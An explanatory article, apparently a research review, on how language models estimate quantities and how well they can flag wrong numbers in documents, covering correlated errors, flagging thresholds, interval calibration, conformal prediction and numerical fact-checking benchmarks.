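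Changing the prompts had less certain effects. When each team member used a different method, such as multiplying factors or bracketing, the error fell by 4.6%. The researchers tested six prompt changes, and this gain was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Making the models' answers more random increased their spread about fourfold but changed the team's error by about 1% at most.

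Recalibration uses known answers to correct new estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič used nine tenths of the questions to fit a straight line predicting the true value from a model's average estimate, both on a log scale, and applied it to the remaining tenth. This reduced the error of a single answer by 2.7% for the median model and by 11.8% for the model that improved most.

The correction removes a model's general tendency to guess too high or too low. It can't remove errors specific to each question, because it uses only the estimate. If a model answers 1 million to two questions whose true answers are 10,000 and 100 million, the correction will move both estimates in the same direction.

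Recalibration strengthens the pull towards the middle instead of undoing it. Extreme estimates are often extreme because they are wrong, so the best-fitting line moves the estimates closer together.

### How far this applies to stronger models

All of these models are small by current standards, and Fortuna and Bertalanič ran them with extended reasoning turned off. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning but also told the models to write the number first, so a model that complied gave its estimate before writing out any factors. The answers may therefore be closer to first impressions than to worked estimates, and models that reason first could make errors that are smaller, less similar, or both.

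Averaging thirty answers also barely helped on the Science Olympiad questions that *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) uses to test how well models judge their own uncertainty. It reduced the median model's error by 1.0%. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to realFP, but the models and prompts were the same in both tests.

Tests suggest that larger models are much more accurate, at least on familiar subjects. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked eleven models for 400 statistics about groups of people, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious or the average salary for a job in a given place. At the highest reasoning setting, the median error was 21% for Gemini 3 Pro, 23% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 37% for GPT-5.2. Smaller models from the same companies had errors of 64% to 91%, except Gemini 3 Flash, at 24%. Newer models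 have since replaced all of these.

The questions were also easier than realFP's in one respect, because many of the answers were percentages, and a guess at a percentage is rarely wrong by a factor of 1,000.

More reasoning didn't reliably reduce error. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at the low reasoning setting to 39% at medium and then stayed about the same, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. In a small trial at the low setting, web search raised the typical error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. Hobor and colleagues chose statistics that don't appear ready-made in published sources, so searches may have turned up figures for similar but different groups. The trial doesn't show that search would increase error when the right figure is available.

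Larger models also err in the same direction. On questions about American health, their median guess was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. Averaging the models' guesses would leave most of that error.

Another way to judge an estimate is by how much real data it could replace. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates with averages from small random samples, such as the average weight of five people from the group in question, and found that a model's estimate was about as accurate as an average of five data points. OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than the five-point average on 74% of health statistics but on only 37% of job-market statistics. In every field tested, combining its estimate with the five data points was more accurate than using the data points alone about 70% of the time. A checker who can find even a few real data points should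 therefore combine them with the model's estimate.

Good related data can help far more. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how well an AI agent did on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. Their estimates correlated with the true success rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The models were adjusting from known quantities, under nearly ideal conditions.

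### When the checker shares the author's mistakes

If an AI wrote the document, a second AI may repeat its errors. Evidence from other tasks suggests that this is common, and more common among better models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

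This affects models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on a version of the test with known answers.

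These studies used models that are now old, but newer work has similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote can't be used to tell which one.

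Measured correlations between models' errors can go into the formula for the effective number of answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and a higher one among the most accurate judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

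| Answers | Correlation of errors | Number | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi estimates, one small model | 0.906 | 30 | 1.10 |
| Fermi estimates, different small models | 0.591 | 30 | 1.65 |
| Forecasts, three models | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Verdicts, ten judges | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 |

Spiro's correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share mistakes, because Spiro defines error as the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who sensibly said 50% about every coin toss would have perfectly correlated errors without having made a mistake. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research on different questions.

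Consulting several models can help when their wrong answers tend to differ. A mathematics problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models that agree are probably correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between different models can be a better guide to correct reasoning than a model trained to grade each step, but only to the extent that the models' errors are independent. Its analysis includes a "shared-error floor", the share of problems on which every model gives the same wrong answer, which counting votes cannot reveal. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) likewise attributes the benefit of combining forecasts to weakly correlated errors, which it distinguishes from mere variety in the answers.

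The correlations can be used to calculate roughly how well a second estimate exposes an error in the first. Suppose an AI-written report contains a guess that is 100 times too high, a log error of 2. If a different model makes its own estimate, with errors of the same spread and a correlation of 0.591, its expected log error is 2 × 0.591, or about 1.2, which makes its estimate about 15 times too high. The two estimates would then differ by a factor of about 7, whereas a correct estimate would differ from the guess by a factor of 100. If the same model does the checking, with a correlation of 0.906, the expected gap is a factor of about 1.5, probably too small to reveal the error.

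These correlations come from small models, and a few questions with extreme answers may influence them too much. But the calculation also shows which errors a second model should catch. A missing zero or a wrong unit in the report is unrelated to any error in the checker's estimate, so all of it appears in the gap between the two figures. A misconception that both models learned from the same sources, such as using the weight of cement for the weight of concrete, mostly cancels out. For such errors, looking up one important input usually helps more than asking another model.

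## Deciding when a gap is large enough to flag

When a rough estimate and a claim disagree, either could be wrong. Rough estimates are rarely exact, so a checker that flagged every disagreement would flag nearly every claim. The checker therefore has to judge whether the gap is larger than the estimate's usual error.

### What a threshold catches

The gap can be measured as the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the claim. If the claim is true, the gap equals the log error of the estimate. Suppose these errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a factor of about 3. About 95% of them will then fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, or between −0.98 and 0.98. A checker who flags every gap outside this range, where the estimate and the claim differ by a factor of more than about 9.5, will flag about 5% of true claims.

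A claim that is ten times too high moves all the gaps down by 1. They now centre on −1, just beyond the threshold, so the checker flags 52% of such claims. A claim that is twice too high moves the gaps by only 0.30, and the checker flags 9%. The general formula is

share flagged = Φ((*m* − *t*) ÷ *s*) + Φ((−*m* − *t*) ÷ *s*)

where *m* is the size of the claim's log error, *t* is the threshold, *s* is the spread of the estimator's errors, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The table applies it to four thresholds, all with a spread of 0.5.

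| Flag gaps above | True claims flagged | Twofold errors | Tenfold errors | Hundredfold errors | Thousandfold errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 23% | 31% | 79% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 9.5 times | 5% | 9% | 52% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 19 times | 1% | 2% | 28% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 100 times | 0.006% | 0.03% | 2% | 50% | 98% |

With the 9.5-fold threshold, this check would have had about an even chance of catching the tenfold error in the black plastic study's safe limit. It would have had a one in four chance of catching the exposure estimate, which was a little over four times too high. It would almost certainly have caught the thousandfold error about Google's water use in Chile.

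The best threshold depends on how much time each false alarm wastes, how much harm a missed error does, and how common errors are. The forecasting system described in *LEAP* (2026) uses a very cautious threshold. It starts from an estimate calculated from data and discards any language-model estimate more than four standard deviations away. Typical causes of such a large gap are a mismatched unit, an out-of-date figure or a mix-up between two assets. With a spread of 0.5, four standard deviations is a factor of 100, as in the last row of the table. The system skips this rule when no data supports its starting estimate, because it then has nothing reliable to compare the model's estimate with.

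A spread of 0.5 corresponds to a median error of a factor of 2.2. Models do better on some questions and far worse on others. The next table shows median errors from tests described earlier, the spreads they imply if the errors are normally distributed, and the thresholds that would flag 5% of true claims.

| Estimator | Median error | Threshold | Twofold errors caught | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
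|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, statistics about groups of people | 1.23 times | 1.8 times | 62% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Spread of 0.5 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times | 9% | 52% | 98% | Over 99% |
| Frontier model, Fermi questions | 6 times | 200 times | 6% | 14% | 40% | 73% |
| Small open models, Fermi questions | 72 times | 250,000 times | 5% | 7% | 11% | 19% |

The same rule for flagging gaps can catch small errors in a country's smoking rate but be nearly useless for an obscure Fermi question, so a checker needs to know how accurate the model is on the kind of quantity in the document.

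Real errors also include more extreme values than a normal distribution would. In a normal distribution, the average size of an error is about 1.2 times the median. Fortuna and Bertalanič found an average of 3.65 orders of magnitude, about twice the median of 1.86, and one answer was wrong by 142 orders of magnitude. A threshold calculated from the median and a normal distribution will probably flag more than 5% of true claims. The formula also assumes that the estimates aren't biased in either direction, but small models tend to guess middling sizes.

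### Blunders and plausible falsehoods

Checking a claim against a rough estimate can catch blunders but rarely catches falsehoods of a believable size. With a spread of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.98, the check flags 5% of true claims and 6% of claims exaggerated by 50%. It is almost no help when a report gives unemployment as 6% and the true figure is 4%, although that difference could decide an election.

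Deliberate falsehoods are the hardest to catch because the person or AI system writing them can choose how far off the figure is. The writer can ask a model similar to the checker for its estimate, then report any figure within a factor of nine of it. Copies of a model make nearly the same errors, so the writer can predict the checker's estimate quite well. A missing zero or a wrong unit is easier to catch because nobody has adjusted it to look reasonable.

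Passing the check is weak evidence that a figure is right. It mostly rules out errors of a factor of a hundred or more, and only if the estimator is fairly accurate.

### Using the model's own interval

The checker can prompt the model for a 95% interval for each quantity and flag any claim outside it. A single threshold would treat all quantities alike, even though a model may estimate the population of France to within 2% but the number of piano tuners there only very roughly.

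This check flags a true claim whenever the model's interval misses the true value, so its false-positive rate is the share of intervals that miss. If a model's 95% intervals contain the true value only 40% of the time, the check will flag 60% of true claims. If one claim in fifty is wrong, at most about one flag in thirty will be on a wrong claim.

Coverage alone isn't enough to judge an interval, though. A model that always answered "between zero and a trillion trillion" would cover nearly everything and catch nothing. Researchers therefore use scores that also penalise width. The Winkler score, or interval score, of an interval from *L* to *U* is

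score = (*U* − *L*) + (2 ÷ α) × distance from the interval to the true value.

The distance is zero if the interval contains the true value. α is the share of intervals that may miss, so for a 95% interval it is 0.05 and each unit of distance adds 40 to the score. A lower score is better.

With that penalty, forecasters score best on average by reporting the interval they believe. Raising the upper end by one unit adds 1 to the width and takes 40 off the penalty if the true value is at least one unit above it. Widening therefore improves the average score as long as the true value lies above the interval more than one time in 40, or 2.5%. The same applies to the lower end, so the best interval leaves a 2.5% chance on each side, as a 95% interval should.

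The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges a whole probability distribution instead of two end points:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**(*x* ≥ *y*))² d*x*.

Here *F*(*x*) is the probability the model assigns to values up to *x*, and *y* is the true value. The term **1**(*x* ≥ *y*) is 0 below the true value and 1 at or above it, which is how *F* would look if the model assigned all its probability to the true value. The CRPS integrates the squared difference between the two curves over *x*. If the model gives a single number with no uncertainty, the CRPS is the absolute error.

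*Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) gives the CRPS without an integral when a model's forecast is uniform between *L* and *U*. If the true value *y* is above the interval, the CRPS is its distance from *U* plus a third of the interval's width. If *y* is inside the interval, the CRPS is ((*y* − *L*)³ + (*U* − *y*)³) ÷ (3(*U* − *L*)²).

Suppose two models estimate the percentage of adults with some health condition. One gives a 95% interval of 10% to 20%, and the other gives 5% to 45%. The table shows their scores if the true figure is 15% or 40%. The CRPS is calculated as if all values inside each interval were equally likely, ignoring the 5% probability outside it.

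| Interval | True value | Contains it? | Winkler score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 15 | Yes | 10 | 0.8 |
| 5 to 45 | 15 | Yes | 40 | 5.8 |
| 10 to 20 | 40 | No | 10 + 40 × 20 = 810 | 20 + 10 ÷ 3 = 23.3 |
| 5 to 45 | 40 | Yes | 40 | 9.0 |

Under both the Winkler score and the CRPS, the narrow interval scores better when it is right, and the wide one scores better when the narrow one misses. The Winkler score penalizes the miss much more heavily. If these were the only two possible values, the narrow interval would have the better average Winkler score only if it missed less than about one time in 27. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that the CRPS can penalize extreme misses quite lightly, so the Winkler score suits a check where the main danger is a confident blunder.

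If researchers score intervals in their original units, the largest quantities dominate, because an interval for a country's budget may be billions of dollars wide. Researchers can avoid this by taking logarithms of the end points and the true value before scoring. An interval from 100 to 1,000 then has the same width as one from 1 million to 10 million.

### How often intervals contain the true value

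In 2025, *LLMs are Overconfident* tested small, cheap models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on FermiEval. The test has 500 Science Olympiad questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and models answer with intervals. Their 99% intervals contained the correct answer only 65% of the time on average.

Asking GPT-4o mini for more certainty made almost no difference to how often its intervals contained the answer. They did so 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90%, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. Its misses were also large. At the 99% level, the Winkler score adds 200 points for each order of magnitude the answer falls outside the interval, and the model's average score was 238. The answer was therefore about 1.2 orders of magnitude outside the interval on average, counting answers inside it as zero. Among the misses alone, the average must have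 been over three orders of magnitude, although a few extreme questions could account for much of that.

Renda and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B in OpenEstimate (2025), asking them for probability distributions for 178 statistics (74 on health, 61 on company finance and 43 on the job market). They found that a model's estimate was about as accurate as an average of five data points. They also compared each model's distribution with one calculated from five data points, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. The CRPS of o4-mini was 1.01 times that of the five-point distribution for company finance, 1.17 times for health and 2.42 times for the job market, so o4-mini was never clearly better.

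The health result seems odd at first, because o4-mini's estimate was closer than the five-point average on 74% of those statistics. The model was probably far off on a few statistics, or too confident in estimates that were slightly off. Across the test, the range around the best models' estimates had to extend two to three standard deviations in each direction to contain 80% of the true values, whereas 1.3 should be enough for a normal distribution. This indicates overconfidence, though the models tended to be underconfident on job-market statistics.

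In April 2026, Hobor and colleagues reported the worst results, from tests of newer and larger models. The models' 95% intervals for 400 statistics about groups of people contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, GPT-5.2 20.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 9.5%.

More reasoning made the intervals somewhat wider but didn't reliably raise their coverage. Web search made the estimates of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro worse. It seemed to help GPT-5.2, whose median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but that result came from only 32 questions and could have been chance. Across all the models, searching gave the better estimate only 40% of the time.

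The wording of the prompt may explain part of this very low coverage. In one of the published questions, the model has to give a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". To a statistician, that usually means the uncertainty from surveying a sample instead of everyone, which in a large survey may be only a percentage point or two. A model that used this meaning would give a narrow interval however unsure it was of the percentage. Renda and colleagues wrote clearer prompts, telling models to express their uncertainty about the true figure for the whole population.

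Refusals could have made the results look too good. GPT-5.2 gave no usable answer to 12% to 17% of the questions, often because it asked for clarification. If models skip the questions they find hardest, their coverage across all the questions would be even lower.

### Results from newer models

Newer models do better on some tasks. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles. The intervals contained the outcome 79.1% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, the weakest model.

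More reasoning usually improved coverage in these tests. When the models received background information instead of a search tool, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at the low reasoning setting to 73% at the high one, while GPT-5.1's coverage peaked at the medium setting. Naming the confidence level in the prompt also helped. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75% when the prompt asked for a 90% interval and 68% when it did not specify a level.

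Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. A check based on these intervals would therefore raise more false alarms about large numbers, where a dropped "thousand" or "million" is also likely.

Models can be overconfident even when they have data to analyze. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models invented datasets and asked them to estimate effects, such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion. The models, which wrote and ran their own analysis code, included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both only slightly older than the best public models. Across 2,231 answers, the 95% intervals contained the true effect 39% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 46%.

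Coverage was 79% when the data contained exact measurements and 29% when the measurements were very noisy. Nearly all the analyses, whether they failed or succeeded, used standard statistical methods to compute the interval. Those methods mainly measure the uncertainty from having a limited number of rows. If the model first has to reconstruct a variable from noisy measurements, the interval should also account for reconstruction errors, which a routine calculation can easily leave out.

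The table shows how many true claims a checker would flag by using these intervals without correction.

| Task | Model | Stated level | Coverage | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science Olympiad estimates | Average of three small models | 99% | 65% | 35% |
| Statistics about groups of people | Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 43% | 57% |
| Statistics about groups of people | GPT-5.2 | 95% | 20% | 80% |
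| Numerical forecasts, with news search | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79% | 21% |
| Numerical forecasts, with news search | GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75% | 25% |
| Effects in invented data | GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 46% | 54% |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show whether models are improving, but Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had higher coverage than their predecessors on the same questions.

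### Why the intervals are too narrow

*LLMs are Overconfident* proposes that models ignore the tails of a distribution, the unlikely values at either end. Under this hypothesis, called the "perception tunnel", a model has a broad range of beliefs about a quantity but considers only one slice of that range in each answer. It then gives the 95% interval for that slice as if it were the interval for the whole range.

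If the slice contains 65% of the model's beliefs, the theory predicts that an interval containing 90% of the slice will cover 0.90 × 65%, or 58.5%. A 95% interval will cover 62% and a 99% interval 64%. GPT-4o mini's actual figures were 63%, 59% and 64%, respectively. The theory explains why coverage hardly rises with the stated confidence level, and why asking for more certainty cannot raise it above the size of the slice.

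It also suggests a remedy. If each answer uses a different slice, the checker can ask many times, then take a low percentile of the lower ends and a high percentile of the upper ends. The study proves that this would recover the model's full range of beliefs if the theory is correct, but doesn't report trying it.

There are reasons to doubt that it would work well. If models drew random slices from a broad range of beliefs, their repeated answers should vary widely, but the small models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests gave very similar answers each time, even when they were badly wrong. Those were different models with settings that limit randomness, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Even recovering everything a model believes wouldn't help if those beliefs didn't include the true value.

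Leban and colleagues' results fit both explanations. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was within 25% of the true effect, but the interval was too narrow. The typical interval in this group would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to include the true effect. In another 27%, the estimate was further off, and the typical interval would have had to be about seven times as wide.

Another approach is to estimate the model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next word or number before picking one. FermiEval built intervals from these probabilities for GPT-4o mini, and coverage rose from 63% to 85% at the 90% level and from 64% to 90% at the 99% level. This method needs no past answers, but many companies don't let users see enough of the probabilities. The 90% intervals also had a worse Winkler score than the model's own, so the extra coverage didn't make up for the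 extra width.

### Correcting the width with past errors

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to make its intervals wide enough to have covered most of those errors, and it doesn't require an explanation of the overconfidence. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the general method. With 19 past errors and a target of 90%, a checker would apply it as follows.

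1. Collect 19 questions with verified answers, of the same kind as the claims in the documents, and ask the model to estimate each one.
2. Calculate the log error of each estimate and ignore its sign.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 18th. The position is (19 + 1) × 0.90 = 18, rounded up when it isn't a whole number.
4. For each new estimate, extend the interval by that error in both directions, and flag any claim outside it.

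Suppose the five largest errors are 0.69, 0.80, 0.95, 1.20 and 2.10. The 18th smallest is 1.20, which is a factor of about 16 (10^1.20). If the model's next estimate is 5,000, the interval runs from about 315 to 79,000.

The method works because, if the 19 old questions and the new one come from the same source in random order, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It therefore has an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of ranking 18 or lower, which would make it no larger than the 18th smallest old error. This does not require the errors to follow a bell curve, and it holds even for a very inaccurate model.

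A higher target needs more past errors. With 19 errors, the position for a 95% target is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the checker uses the largest error. For 99%, the position is 19.8, which rounds up to 20. There is no 20th error, so the interval becomes infinite, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) notes. A 99% target requires at least 99 verified answers.

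The recipe above gives every estimate an interval of the same width on a log scale. To keep some of the model's own judgement, Hobor and colleagues divided each past error by the width of the interval the model had given, then multiplied the width of each new interval by a number derived from these ratios. This brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model, setting and topic.

The correction typically used a multiplier between 2 and 5. The formula extends the interval by that many original widths on each side of the estimate, so the new intervals would be four to ten times as wide, not two to five times as Hobor and colleagues describe. They also recommend at least 15 verified answers for each model and topic, although a 95% target needs at least 19.

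Scaling the gap by the model's own interval helps only if the model gives wider intervals when it is less accurate. Qin and Andriushchenko found that all the models they tested did this to some degree. Renda and colleagues found a useful link between uncertainty and error for health statistics, but not consistently for company finance or the job market. Where the link is weak, a fixed width on a log scale may work just as well.

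FermiEval used a third version, which moves both ends of the model's interval outward by the same amount. Coverage of the 99% intervals rose to about 99%, and the Winkler score fell by 54% to 62%, depending on the model. A lower Winkler score is better, and the score penalizes width, so the wider intervals were an overall improvement.

Widening the intervals also lets more wrong claims through. A model with a spread of 0.5 might give 95% intervals that all have the same width and cover only 40% of true values. Uncorrected, these intervals would flag 94% of tenfold errors and 60% of true claims. Widened to cover 95% of true values, they would flag 52% of tenfold errors and 5% of true claims. The uncorrected intervals would score better on a test that counted only detected errors, even though they would flag twofold errors only slightly more often than true claims (66% versus 60%).

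### What the correction leaves open

Conformal prediction guarantees that intervals contain the true value at a chosen rate, but the intervals can be too wide to be useful. Each of the small models Fortuna and Bertalanič tested was wrong by more than a factor of 100 on at least 30% of questions. A fixed-width 90% interval for any of them would therefore have to extend by more than a factor of 100 in both directions, so its upper end would be over 10,000 times its lower end.

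The 90% is also an average over all questions. Coverage could be 98% on familiar topics and 82% on specialised ones without breaking the guarantee. Uneven coverage is likely in practice. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. The paper studied confidence in answers, not intervals, but if intervals follow the same pattern, a single correction will leave them too wide for easy questions and too narrow for hard ones.

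*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) points out that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual question without further assumptions. A checker can still make a separate correction for each topic if there are enough verified answers on that topic.

The guarantee also averages over the possible choices of the 19 past questions. A checker who happens to pick 19 easy questions will get intervals that are too narrow until the next correction. With a target of 90%, a correction based on 19 errors has about a one in twelve chance of giving a true coverage below 80%. Using a few hundred past errors makes this very unlikely.

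The assumption most likely to fail is that the new questions resemble the old ones. The past questions need verified answers, so they tend to be about quantities that somebody has measured and published. A model may have seen many of those answers in training. A rough estimate is most valuable when nobody has published the figure, and the model's errors are probably larger there than on the past questions. Checkers can reduce this problem by drawing a random sample of figures from the documents they receive, paying someone to verify them, and repeating this whenever the model or the prompt changes.

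## Comparing a claim with outside evidence, and checking policy documents

If an official body has already measured something similar, comparing a claim with that measurement is usually a more precise test than comparing it with a rough estimate, as long as the claim and the measurement cover the same thing.

### From billions to one household

Policy papers often give totals in billions, which few readers can judge. In an invented example, a paper says that a government will insulate the homes of all 40 million households in the country for $3 billion. That is $75 per household, which would not pay for much building work.

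The checker then looks for an official figure of the same kind. Suppose an audit of an earlier programme put the cost at $3,000 per home, 40 times as much. Before calling the claim wrong, the checker compares the two figures' definitions, dates and populations.

| Question | What the checker finds | Official figure | Claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment yet | | $3,000 | $75 | 40 |
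| Same definition? | The government paid only half of the $3,000 | $1,500 | $75 | 20 |
| Same date? | Prices have since risen by 40% | $2,100 | $75 | 28 |
| Same population? | Only 10 million homes still need insulation | $2,100 | $300 | 7 |

Whether a ratio of 7 is suspicious depends on how much official figures of this kind vary. If the costs of earlier programmes differed by at most a factor of two, a factor of seven needs an explanation. The $3 billion may be the annual budget of a programme that runs for seven years, which would remove the gap, or the money may insulate only 1.4 million homes. The checker can't tell which from the ratio alone, but can now ask the author a precise question.

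Adjustments can also explain away a real error. A checker who wants the claim to pass can usually find another adjustment that changes the result by a factor of two, so each one needs support in the documents. The calculation should also include adjustments that widen the gap, like the one for prices here.

Restating a figure as a share of a known total takes one division and can show that the figure is impossible, because a part can't exceed the whole. If the same paper promised to save households $50 billion a year on heating, and they spend $40 billion a year on it, the promise would be impossible to keep.

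A language model can do the division and search for the official figure, but choosing the right figure is harder. In tests by Hobor and colleagues, web search made some models' estimates worse.

### Finding evidence and reading it

Researchers test this skill on claims that professional fact-checkers have already judged. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) presents QuanTemp++, a collection of about 15,000 real claims with numbers or dates. Each is labelled true, false or conflicting (mostly meaning partly true). The collection also has about 166,000 pieces of evidence from the web. The researchers left out fact-checking sites and anything published after the claim so that a model can't look up the verdict.

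The usual score is macro-F1. The F1 score for a label combines the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct with the share of the claims that should have the label that receive it. Macro-F1 averages these scores across the labels, on a scale from 0 to 100, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The table shows how RoBERTa, a small, old language model, scored with different evidence after training on the task.

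| Evidence | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None, only the claim | 50.7 |
| Found by searching for the claim itself | 55.3 |
| Found with search phrases based on the fact-checker's article | 58.9 |
| All the evidence collected for the claim | 59.1 |
| The fact-checker's article | 62.9 |

The better search phrases raised the share of relevant evidence among the top ten results from 32% to 54%, but the verdicts improved by less than 4 points. Even when given the article that explained the correct verdict, the model scored only 63, so its main weakness was reading the evidence. A stronger model would probably gain more from a better search, but it would need another way to find the phrases, since a new claim has no fact-checker's article yet.

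Teams compete on similar claims in CheckThat!, an annual fact-checking contest. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) reports best macro-F1 scores of 59.5 in English, 50.3 in Spanish and 96.2 in Arabic. The Arabic claims were easier because they had no "conflicting" label. One team won in all three languages with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that it had trained on the task. It was the only team to beat the organisers' earlier result in English, but the difference was not statistically significant.

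The lowest English score, 25.57, is exactly what a program would get by calling every claim false. Of the 3,656 test claims, 2,275 were false, so the program would have an F1 of 76.7 for that label and 0 for the other two. The contest ranked teams by macro-F1, the average of the three labels' F1 scores, because such a program would still have an accuracy of 62%.

Good results on familiar claims may not carry over to new ones. In *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model that scored 94.5 on claims held back from their own collection but 42.4 on the contest's new claims. The 94.5 also fails a sanity check, because the model's scores on the three labels were 89.9, 93.0 and 82.3, which average 88.4. The drop is large either way, which is a good reason to test a checker on recent documents before relying on it.

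The 2026 contest put more weight on reasoning. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which each claim comes with 20 chains of reasoning by GPT-4o mini. Teams had to build a system that ranks the chains and then gives a verdict. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) reports that one team's system reached a macro-F1 of 84.9 in Arabic, again with two labels, and 59.0 in English. Splitting claims into smaller parts before checking them lowered the English score to 55.8.

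Sinha and Shrestha's English scores were 88.8 for false claims, 72.4 for true ones and 12.7 for conflicting ones. These average 58.0, but the reported macro-F1 is 59.0, so one of the four figures is probably a misprint. Their simpler system, which mostly counts words and matching numbers, scored 58.8, so it had the better macro-F1 if the label scores are right.

The overall scores understate how well language models would do at sanity checks. Most of the shortfall in English comes from partly true claims, and deciding whether a claim is misleading takes more than spotting a wrong number.

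### Wrong numbers that models accept

A more direct test is to change the number in a true claim and see whether the model notices. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) did this with 260 true claims from the original QuanTemp collection, giving the models the correct evidence each time. Some changes produced a wrong value, such as a number raised by 10% and written in words, or a random number of the same length. Others put a minus sign in front of a percentage or masked the number with # symbols. A model passed if it called the altered claim false.

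In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI has since superseded. They also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a mix of original and altered claims.

| Claim | Correct verdict | GPT-5.4 Pro (%) | Qwen3-8B before training (%) | Qwen3-8B after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | True | 78 | 86 | 93 |
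| Wrong value after "about" | False | 93 | 85 | 96 |
| Wrong value in words | False | 86 | 70 | 96 |
| Range that excludes the right value | False | 93 | 82 | 96 |
| Random value of the same length | False | 90 | 87 | Over 99 |
| Minus sign added | False | 39 | 27 | 98 |
| Number hidden | False | 17 | 9 | 100 |

GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 74% on the altered claims, but much of the shortfall came from alterations that involved minus signs or replaced numbers with # symbols. Policy papers rarely hide numbers this way, and it is debatable whether a claim with a missing number is false. When the altered claim contained an ordinary wrong value, GPT-5.4 Pro rejected it 86% to 93% of the time.

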